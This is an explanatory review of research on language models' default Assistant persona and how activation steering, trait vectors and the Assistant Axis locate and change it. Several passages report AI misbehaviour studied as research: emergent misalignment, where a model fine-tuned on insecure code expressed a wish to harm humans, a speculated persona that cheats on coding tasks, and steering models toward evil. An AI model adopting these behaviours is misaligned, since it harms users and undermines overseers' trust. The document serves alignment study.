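# Steering a language model's default assistant persona from the inside

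## What a default persona is and where it can be changed

A large language model predicts text. Companies turn such models into chat assistants by training them further on conversations. The resulting chat model behaves fairly consistently. It is helpful and polite, declines to plan crimes, and readily describes itself as an AI. Researchers call the character behind these answers the Assistant. It is the model's default persona, the character it plays unless the prompt asks for another. The same model can play a pirate or a cruel stranger on request, and it sometimes stops behaving like the Assistant without being asked to.

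The simplest way to adjust the persona is through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Researchers are increasingly trying to find the persona in a model's parameters (the numbers it stores) and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and change it there, so that good behavior does not depend on an instruction. Most of this work uses open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, which anyone can download and examine. The results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models, which are largely closed to outside researchers.

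### From text predictor to Assistant

Training starts with pre-training, which produces a base model. A developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. Good prediction requires modeling characters as well as grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation has to be consistent with what Linda believes and what David wants. Predicting novels, speeches and forum threads repeatedly requires this kind of modeling, so a base model learns to imitate a great many characters.

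A pretrained model can already act as a crude assistant. If the input looks like a transcript in which an Assistant answers a user helpfully, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. Askell and colleagues got this effect in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. Post-training makes this behavior permanent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it moves toward the answers that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for answers or actions that score well.

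Many authors use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a usable definition: the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A person may write stiffly at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because their values are the same in both. By this definition, a chat model can joke with one user and be solemn with the next without changing persona, as long as its values stay the same.

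### The persona selection model

In February 2026 Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing for the AI company Anthropic, gave the name "persona selection model" to an account of this process that other writers had been developing since 2022. It holds that a model learns many characters in pre-training, that post-training selects and refines one of them, and that this character's traits largely determine how the chat model behaves. The other characters remain in the model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes post-training as shifting weight toward the Assistant and making it a privileged persona among many.

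The account treats every training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a developer trains the model to give reply y to prompt x, and take two candidate characters, A and B. Then, roughly:

odds of A over B after training = odds before × P(y given x and A) / P(y given x and B)

If A is more likely than B to give that reply, the Assistant becomes more like A, including in ways unrelated to the example. The formula is an idealisation, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict reading, in which fine-tuning does nothing else. They also accept that post-training teaches new skills. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it.

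The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to slip security holes into code, and it then expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. In a related experiment, training on archaic names for birds led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Both results make sense if the examples change the model's estimate of who is speaking, but would be bizarre if training taught isolated habits. The same reasoning explains a remedy called inoculation prompting. When the training prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the broad misalignment does not appear.

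Some everyday behaviour also seems to come from pre-training. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about a secret goal, the model completed the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training probably didn't reward either response directly, but both are easy to find in the pre-training text.

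A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* objected that it explains results only after the fact. Careless programmers far outnumber saboteurs, the commenter argued, so supporters could also have claimed success if the model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless. Marks replied that the training examples insert flaws too blatantly to look like ordinary carelessness, and that only the change from the original model matters. The formula supports the second point, since the rarity of saboteurs affects the starting odds but not the update. But someone still has to judge how much likelier a saboteur is to write such code, and here they already knew the result when they judged it. The commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance. *Story Imprinting* (2026), published seven months later, comes closer to that. Researchers fine-tuned models only on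 third-person stories about human characters, with no Assistant in them, and the Assistant took on the characters' traits.

### The parts inside a model

If the Assistant draws on characters from pre-training, some trace of them should be visible inside the model. Looking for it requires some knowledge of the model's internal structure.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. It begins as a stored representation of the token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on the current token alone. Neither overwrites the vector h. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result:

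h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An MLP divides further into neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) defines a neuron as a single number in the MLP's middle stage. Each neuron has a fixed vector, and the larger the number, the more of that vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. Attention heads also add vectors to the residual stream, which is why *Weight Patching* (2026) can treat heads and neurons as comparable units when it searches for the parts responsible for a behaviour.

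Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights while it processes a text. Every component works by adding to the residual stream, so a researcher can add to it too, and the addition carries forward to all later layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) identifies this as the property that makes activation steering possible.

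Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as truthfulness corresponds to a direction in activation space, and adding a vector in that direction to an activation strengthens the concept. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) base their case for steering on a weaker version of the hypothesis, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work.

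Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. A researcher averages a model's activations over flattering answers and gets (4, 3), then over blunt answers and gets (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length one. This is a trait vector for sycophancy; many papers would call it a persona vector. Now the model reads a new text and its activation is h = (2, 1). The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

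0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The value 2 is also the projection of h on v, or how far the activation extends along that direction, because v has length one. The flattering average projects to 4.8 and the blunt one to −0.2, so the new text is slightly nearer the blunt end. To remove the flattery, the researcher subtracts 2v from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on v is zero.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, here 2 / 2.24, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The calculation is the same for real residual streams, which have thousands of entries.

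### Looking for characters in a base model

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used these tools to study when trait vectors form. They looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 snapshots of the open model OLMo-3-7B from across its pre-training. A base model has not learned to obey system prompts, so the researchers described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue the text. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses, rated each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept the continuations that passed on both ratings and subtracted averages, as in the example above.

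Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, although steering the base model toward humour barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early snapshots also pushed the finished chat model toward the trait. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pre-training, but that is still a real, if loose, relation, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to zero. The team got qualitatively similar results on a second model, Apertus-8B.

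Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. That conclusion seems too broad for an experiment on four traits in two small models. The experiment shows that a finished chat model still responds to steering along directions from pre-training, but it doesn't show whether those directions produce the model's ordinary behaviour.

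Other internal evidence supports this. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), simple classifiers detected emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of chat models. The Assistant Axis, a direction that runs from the average role-played character to the default Assistant, also exists in base models. Marks and colleagues caution that representations inherited from pre-training may simply be easier to interpret than those a model learns later, in which case researchers will keep finding inherited ones. Post-training does create some new representations. They made up under 1% of the features examined in one study, but they tend to concern behaviour specific to chat models, such as refusal.

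### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues do not know whether a chat model could still surprise someone who knew everything about the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals. They describe a range of views. At one end, the underlying model is a "masked shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, with alien goals of its own and the Assistant as its mask. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own. In the "router" view, which falls in between, a simple mechanism from post-training selects which persona to play.

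The router matters most for anyone trying to make a model honest by editing a persona. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains the model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets a false answer in both cases, but Bob is not lying, so a direction for dishonesty might not detect the second case.

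One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's turns. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that promised one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, and let the model finish the user's sentence. When heads led to a task the model prefers and tails to a repugnant one, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the model leaned toward the preferred task, while its base model stayed near even odds. This rules out the idea that a chat model is a pure predictor with an Assistant attached, but it doesn't settle whether the preferences belong to the underlying model or are traits of the Assistant that affect everything the model writes.

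*On the functional self of LLMs*, a research agenda from July 2025, asks a related question and explains more clearly why the answer matters. A model might have a stable character distinct from the Assistant. It might have fully internalised the Assistant, which would be good news. Or it might have only personas, with the Assistant as the one that usually appears, which would mean that current training is shallow and that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) will be very hard to prevent.

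Reinforcement learning is the main reason to think this account may need to change. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer post, raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like. In *RL creates split personas*, Betley (2026) worries more specifically about training tasks that reward cheating. General alignment training may cancel the general lesson that cheating is fine but leave the narrower lesson that it is fine in situations like those tasks. The model would then have a well-behaved persona for conversation and another for difficult coding tasks. Betley offers this as a framing, without new experiments. If it is right, researchers who measure a model's default persona in chat could learn little about how the same model behaves as an agent.

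### Four places to intervene

Conduct can change at the prompt, in the activations, in the weights or through training.

A prompt changes only the input and needs no technical access or data. Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, as in the subtraction of 2v above, and stops when the operator turns it off. A weight edit alters stored parameters directly, for example by removing a direction from what certain layers can write, and it lasts without any extra code or text. Training also changes weights, but an optimiser finds the change using examples or rewards that the developer supplies. Big laboratories already use training to shape personality. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this "character training" as very important inside companies but with little academic literature.

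The first reason to go beyond the prompt is that prompts fail easily. Anyone running an open-weight model can delete the system prompt, and a user can contradict it. In a long conversation, the system prompt becomes a small and distant part of the text the model is processing, and models do show persona drift, moving away from the default as the conversation goes on. Ostermann and colleagues add that results from prompting vary with phrasing and the order of examples. In *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026) are more concerned about unfamiliar contexts, where they think it is worse for a capable model to change its propensities than to lose some ability. They point to GPT-4o settling into a personality that drew users into unhealthy attachment.

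These arguments favour some of the three internal methods more than others. Anyone who controls the machine can delete steering code as easily as a system prompt. But steering is harder for users to override, because they can write any prompt but cannot access the activations. Only a change to the weights is copied along with the model, and further fine-tuning can undo it.

### The case for studying personas

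*A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues for targeting a model's persona rather than each bad behaviour separately. Developers can train a model in only some of the situations where it needs to behave well. According to the paper, models learn traits that occur together in human writing as bundles, and post-training recombines these existing bundles into the Assistant. When training brings out some traits of a bundle, the others therefore tend to follow, even in situations that training didn't cover. If so, a persona would predict untested behaviour, and changing the persona would change that behaviour too.

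This would help most where direct training is difficult. To train a model never to exploit flaws in its tests, a developer needs tests without flaws. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that instructing a model to be strictly aligned can even backfire if training then rewards its inevitable lapses. The group also cares about which bad traits a misaligned system would have, since a spiteful or sadistic system could do more harm than an indifferent one.

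In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI have since tested whether a model with one good trait tends to have others. They first compared the scores of many OpenAI models across a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, above chance but weak, so doing well on one test was only slightly associated with doing well on another. They then trained two models identically for 95% of the computing budget. For the remaining 5%, they trained one of them on health conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. That model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and cheating on code. Good traits seem to improve together under training more than the correlations alone would suggest.

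The Center on Long-Term Risk calls its programme a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. The bet could fail if strong optimisation produces the same propensities whatever persona a model starts with, or if the personas of very capable systems are alien to human intuition. A reader of the group's post raised the more immediate problem that the training data contain far too many personas to study one by one, so researchers need to know which ones affect a model's behaviour, when, and how strongly.

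## Finding a direction for the Assistant in a model's activations

A chat model can play too many characters to study one at a time, so researchers have looked for a few directions in activation space that account for most of the differences between characters. In particular, they have looked for one that separates the default Assistant from the others. Their method extends a simpler one for finding single traits.

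### Trait vectors

The sycophancy vector worked out earlier is an example of a general recipe:

trait vector = (mean activation over responses with the trait) − (mean activation over responses without it)

Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the subject matter mostly cancels out, leaving whatever differs consistently between the two sets. Ideally that is only the trait, but it can include anything that tends to accompany the trait, such as shorter sentences or a different tone.

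Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used an automated version of this recipe that dates from 2025. A strong language model takes a description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts (one prompt in each pair encourages the trait, the other discourages it), forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide for an LLM judge. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt while the researchers record its residual stream. They take the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt and keep the vector from the layer where steering works best. They use the other half of the questions to test the result.

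Chat models often refuse prompts that ask for cruelty, and each polite refusal counted among the cruel responses pulls the two averages closer together. Researchers therefore usually have the judge score each response, then discard those that don't show the trait. In the pre-training study described earlier, Moskvoretskii and colleagues considered this filter crucial for very early snapshots, which have a limited grasp of language.

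The same study gives some evidence that vectors found with this recipe work on more than one kind of text. The team extracted a vector for evil from a base model in three ways, using descriptions of a character, dialogues and short narratives, and tested each vector on all three kinds of text. Unsteered text scored about 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and the vectors raised that by an average of 10 to 13 points. The vector from dialogues had no clear effect on narratives, but every other combination of vector and text had one. In every test, the standard deviation of the effect across individual answers was larger than the average rise.

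Choosing how much of a vector to add is hard because activations are much longer in some models than in others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length, which makes settings comparable between snapshots. But the same fraction can still have a strong effect on one trait and almost none on another. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far mean-difference vectors could push small models while the average coherence score stayed at 75 or above. For hallucination, or making things up, the vectors reached trait scores of 98.7 in Qwen3-8B and 97.2 in Gemma-3-4B, but for evil they reached only 3.3 and 21.2. A controller trained on examples of each trait reached 71.5 and 68.9 for evil in the same two models. The models could therefore write coherent evil text, but adding one fixed vector was a poor way to elicit it.

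### Adding and subtracting traits

If traits are directions, they should combine by ordinary vector arithmetic. Feng and colleagues tested this with the Big Five, the standard five-dimensional description of human personality. They extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each dimension, including outgoing and solitary for extraversion and nervous and calm for neuroticism.

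They first varied the steering strength. With no steering, the model scored 13.0 out of 100 for nervousness. Adding the nervous vector once raised the score to 45.6, and adding it twice raised it to 96.8. Some traits had little room to rise. The model already scored 93.5 for dependability, for example, and steering barely changed that. Self-interest had room to rise but only went from 7.7 to 20.8 at double strength, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

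The team tested combinations of vectors with an adapted 44-item personality questionnaire. Models' descriptions of their own personality often don't match their behaviour, so the team turned each item into a scenario and had a judge rate what the model did. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. For most traits, the questionnaire score rose nearly linearly with steering strength, with correlations above 0.9.

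How cleanly this works depends on the angles between the vectors. Adding α times a vector v to an activation changes its projection on another direction u, of length one, by

α × (v · u)

If v and u are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the second trait is unaffected. If v has length 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.25 with u, each unit of α also moves the second trait by 1. Feng and colleagues are generous in calling their vectors approximately orthogonal, meaning close to right angles. Opposite ends of the same dimension have strongly negative similarities, as they should, but some unrelated traits overlap too. The nervous vector resembles the careless one, perhaps because anxious characters in the training text also tend to be clumsy or distracted. The team found such side effects predictable, which is good enough for adjusting a personality but less reassuring for someone who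 wants to remove one trait and leave everything else alone.

The researchers also built a system that chooses a new mixture before each reply. The model reads the conversation and predicts a strength between −2 and 2 for each dimension, and the system adds the corresponding vectors. Across six models, a judge preferred the steered replies to the unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons. The steered replies won only 48% to 61% of comparisons on the depth and relevance of their information.

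### From traits to roles

Trait vectors require a researcher to decide in advance which traits matter. The default Assistant is a whole character, and no obvious list of traits defines it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play a very large number of characters, then looked at where the Assistant fell among them.

The team worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to create 275 human and non-human roles, from gamer and editor to oracle and hive. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role. The researchers also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every system prompt, which produced 1,200 responses per role and 330,000 per model.

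To capture the default persona, the team asked each model the same 240 questions without assigning it a role. They asked each question once with no system prompt and four times with a prompt such as "Respond as yourself", which again gave 1,200 responses.

An LLM judge then sorted the role-play responses into three groups. In the first, the model fully plays the role and doesn't mention being an AI. In the second, it still identifies as an AI but takes on some of the role's qualities. In the third, it refuses or stays out of character. The researchers discarded the third group and kept the first two separate, so a single role could produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". A group needed at least ten responses to produce a vector.

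For each surviving group, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each response, and then over the responses. The result is a role vector. Unlike a trait vector, it is a plain average, with nothing subtracted yet. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which borrows the procedure to detect deception and sycophancy, gives it as a formula. In simplified notation:

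role vector r = (1/n) × (sum, over the role's n responses, of the mean activation across response tokens)

centred role vector = r − (mean of all role vectors)

The second step removes what all the roles have in common, such as answering questions in English, and leaves only the differences between characters.

### Persona space

Each centred role vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find the directions in which these points are most spread out. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

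For example, suppose four roles have the centred vectors (3, 4), (−3, −4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first component is (0.6, 0.8). The first two roles project to 5 and −5 on it and the other two project to 0, so the variance along it is (25 + 25 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 12.5. The second component is (0.8, −0.6), where the projections are 0, 0, 1 and −1 and the variance is 0.5. The first component therefore explains 12.5 / 13, or about 96%, of the variance, so each role's position along it captures most of the differences between the roles.

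Real role vectors are less tidy, but they need far fewer dimensions than the models have available.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors after filtering | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components that explain 70% of the variance between roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Rough meaning of the second component | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual |

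This compactness applies only to differences between characters. When Lu and colleagues measured 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of persona space explained between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations. They think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of what the model is writing.

In all three models, the first component has roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant towards one end, and bard, ghost and trickster towards the other. Each model has its own activation space, so activations can't be compared directly across models. The researchers instead compared the roles' loadings, which measure how closely each role aligns with the component in a given model. Loadings on the first component correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. Qwen and Llama also have similar second components, with a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's is different, and Gemma's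 third component has almost nothing in common with the third components of the other two models.

Lu and colleagues then projected the default Assistant into this space. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles along each component, the Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component. It was closer to the middle on the other nine of the top ten components, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. Generalist was the only role among the five most similar to the Assistant in all three models. The least similar roles included fool, zealot and narcissist in Gemma and Llama, and poet, leviathan and pirate in Qwen.

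This result is striking because PCA isn't designed to look for the Assistant. But its output depends on the vectors it is given. Lu and colleagues included both "fully" and "somewhat" versions of many roles, which differ largely in whether the model still calls itself an AI. That choice may have helped make the first component Assistant-like. A second analysis, which used vectors for 240 traits instead of roles and had no such split, suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Its first component still ran from traits one would expect of an assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, to ones like flippant, mercurial and bitter.

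The main way in which personas differ always depends on which list of personas is analyzed. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) applied PCA to a different list, of 385 trait directions. The first component explained 37% of the variance and concerned intellectual refinement and competence, and the second explained 22% and concerned warmth. These are close to the two axes psychologists found in the 1960s when they asked people which trait words were similar.

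### The Assistant Axis

For the rest of their experiments, Lu and colleagues went back to the mean-difference recipe. They define the Assistant Axis at each layer as

Assistant Axis = (mean activation over default responses) − (mean of all "fully role-playing" role vectors)

The higher the projection of a model's activations on this axis, the more they resemble those of its default persona rather than those of a role-played character. (*Where is the Mind?* uses the same name for the first principal component, which is a slightly different direction.) The cosine similarity between the axis and the first component is above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, which is very high for vectors with this many dimensions. Even so, at a similarity of 0.71, about half of the axis's squared length lies outside the first component.

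Lu and colleagues prefer the mean difference mainly because the first component does not always capture how Assistant-like a role is. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three main models, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default persona was not at either end of it. Otherwise, the two directions behaved similarly in most tests, although the mean difference worked better for blocking jailbreaks.

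The mean difference has the opposite weakness, because subtracting one average from another always produces a direction, whether or not "being the Assistant" has a special role in the model. Evidence that the axis is important therefore has to come from the PCA result, which held in three models and failed in a fourth, and from steering experiments. Steering away from the Assistant end makes models more likely to claim other identities, and steering towards it makes persona-based jailbreaks less successful.

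The axis also reflects any other differences between the two sets of responses. The judge counted a response as full role-play only if, among other things, the model did not mention being an AI. Default responses come from a model with no role to play. The axis therefore mixes identifying as an AI, having the Assistant's temperament, and not being in character. In Qwen, traits at the Assistant end include transparent, grounded and flexible, while those at the far end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. This sounds as much like a contrast between plain and theatrical writing as one between good and bad character.

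Later work has tended to use the axis cautiously. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction between Assistant and role-play activations, but uses it only as a measuring scale, without assuming that it is the unique direction for the Assistant. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) recomputes the axis from 88 traits and treats it as separate from both the direction for refusing harmful requests and a trait vector for compliance. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) instead builds a vector for the role of the user. Most assistant-like traits, especially accommodating, rational and cooperative, point modestly away from this vector. The axis may also vary with the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the Chinese axis is an outlier.

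### What base models already contain

According to the persona selection model, post-training selects the Assistant from characters the language model has already learned. If so, something like the Assistant Axis should exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

The researchers first repeated the role analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. A base model can't reliably follow a system prompt, so they gave it the responses that the chat version had written and recorded its activations as it read them. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default Assistant again fell at one end of the first component. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it reads them, but not that it would have written anything like those responses.

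The second test addresses that gap by using the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base versions. The researchers gave the base models the start of a sentence in which a speaker describes themselves, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and let them continue it 400 times at each steering strength. A judge then sorted the continuations by the kind of person who seemed to be speaking.

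Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pre-training text, and that post-training later attaches other associations to it, such as being an AI. This is a reasonable reading, and the human professions are the best evidence for it. If post-training had built the direction from nothing, we would not expect it to have such a coherent meaning in a model without post-training. But the evidence is limited to two base models and a handful of sentence openings.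 The test also shows the effect of adding the direction to a base model, which may differ from how the model uses it on its own.

Other studies found similar evidence of inheritance. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated an earlier analysis of emotion vectors in a base version of Gemma. The first component ran from pleasant to unpleasant emotions and explained 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in the original study. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked their trait vectors through the stages of post-training. The directions survived, but steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective, mainly during preference training. In one exception, vectors for evil taken from Apertus-8B before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

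The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* froze the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base and trained one steering vector for each layer. With these vectors added, the base model behaved like a chat model, consistently referring to itself as an AI assistant and ending its turns properly. The title is a little misleading, since fitting the vectors is itself a form of training, and some of the Assistant may have come from the training examples. But one vector per layer has far fewer parameters than the model's billions of weights, so most of the ability to act as an assistant must already have been in the base model.

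### The chat template and the "I'm just an AI" voice

Being an AI is the part of the Assistant that seems least likely to come from human characters. When asked about themselves, chat models often reply that they are just an AI and have no feelings. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) investigated how much these replies depend on the chat template, the fixed markers at the start and end of each conversation turn. Users normally never see these markers, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out and supply plain text.

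Maczan compared base and chat versions of eight models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The chat versions ran both with and without the template. An LLM judge checked each response for disclaimers ("I'm just a language model") and for what Maczan calls the experiential voice ("I feel", "I wonder"). On questions that invited the models to talk about themselves, the average rates were:

| | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, with template |
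|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Experiential voice | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Removing the template made disclaimers rarer and talk of feelings more common in all eight models, although the weights were the same. With the template, Gemma 2 9B answered a question about what it feels like to be itself by denying that it has feelings or personal experiences. Without the template, it described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me". Post-training also matters, since the chat models gave disclaimers three times as often as the base models even without the template.

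Maczan then applied the mean-difference recipe to three of the models, subtracting the average activation without a disclaimer from the average with one, at the middle layer. Adding twice this vector at every generated token had the following effect on the share of responses with a disclaimer:

| | No template | No template, vector added | Template | Template, vector added | Template, vector subtracted |
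|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Without the template, the vector brought disclaimers back to at least the level that the template produces. The usable range of strengths was narrow. A strength of 1 had very little effect, and 15% of responses were incoherent at a strength of 3.

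As a control, Maczan added a random vector of the same length. This made little difference in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it reduced disclaimers by 25 percentage points. Subtracting the real vector from Qwen reduced them by only 10 points, which is weak evidence that the direction is responsible for the disclaimers. The results for adding the real vector are more convincing, because it increased disclaimers in Qwen while the random vector reduced them.

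The disclaimer vector reproduces only half of what the template does, because the template also suppresses the experiential voice. When Maczan subtracted the vector, disclaimers fell, but the experiential voice, in which a model talks about its feelings, changed little. A separate vector for the experiential voice was not the reverse of the disclaimer vector. Their cosine similarity was between 0.17 and 0.44, where exact opposites would have given −1, perhaps because both voices involve a model talking about itself. Adding the experiential vector worked in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, which uses that voice too rarely to give a clean average.

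Maczan's main conclusion is that neither voice is good evidence of what a model is really like, since a formatting choice can switch between them. The finding also makes the Assistant Axis harder to use as a gauge. A projection is a single number, and a fall in it could mean that the model has stopped describing itself as an AI, has started describing feelings, or both, which are separate changes at least in these small models.

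## Finding the features and neurons behind a persona

The Assistant Axis mixes several things together, so researchers have also looked for smaller parts that might separate them. Some are features, which are directions that a second network learns from the model's activations. Others are neurons in the model itself.

Researchers who link a feature or neuron to a persona may be making any of three claims. The weakest is correlation, meaning that it is active when the model takes on the persona. A stronger claim is control, meaning that changing it changes the persona. The strongest is reliance, meaning that the model uses it to produce the persona when nobody intervenes. Control does not establish reliance, because changing a feature or neuron can change the persona even if the model does not normally use it to produce that persona. Control is enough for someone who only wants to steer a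 model, but explaining where the default persona comes from requires evidence of reliance, which is much harder to get.

### Sparse autoencoders

The residual stream of a mid-sized model has a few thousand entries, but the model probably represents far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as storing concepts along nearly perpendicular directions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many such directions. But many concepts then share the same entries, so an entry rarely means anything on its own.

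A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. It learns a long list of directions f₁, f₂ and so on, called features. For each activation h, it computes how active every feature is and rebuilds h from the active ones:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ + a constant

Training pushes the network to rebuild h accurately while keeping nearly all of a₁ to aₘ at zero. One sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, 32 times the number of entries in the residual stream, and only 64 are active at once.

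The two-number residual stream from earlier shows why sparsity helps. Suppose the activation is (3, 4). The network could rebuild it from the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 3 and 4. If it has also learned the feature (0.6, 0.8), it needs only that one, with an activation of 5. When a network is trained on activations from many flattering answers, sparsity therefore favors learning the sycophancy direction, even though nobody has labeled the answers as sycophantic.

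The main advantage of features over trait vectors is that researchers don't have to choose a trait in advance. But the features are unnamed, so researchers or a language model must read the passages in which each feature is most active and write a short label. The label is based on a correlation, so a feature labelled "sarcasm" may respond to something else that accompanies sarcasm in those passages.

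Most sparse autoencoders also work on one token at a time, whereas a persona lasts for a whole conversation. In preliminary work from June 2026, researchers at Anthropic averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. This produced far fewer features to read, and they captured more of a transcript's high-level characteristics.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

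Researchers need a way to narrow the search because there are hundreds of thousands of features. One way is to use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, changes the Assistant's character but leaves the model otherwise nearly the same. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning should therefore reveal relatively few differences.

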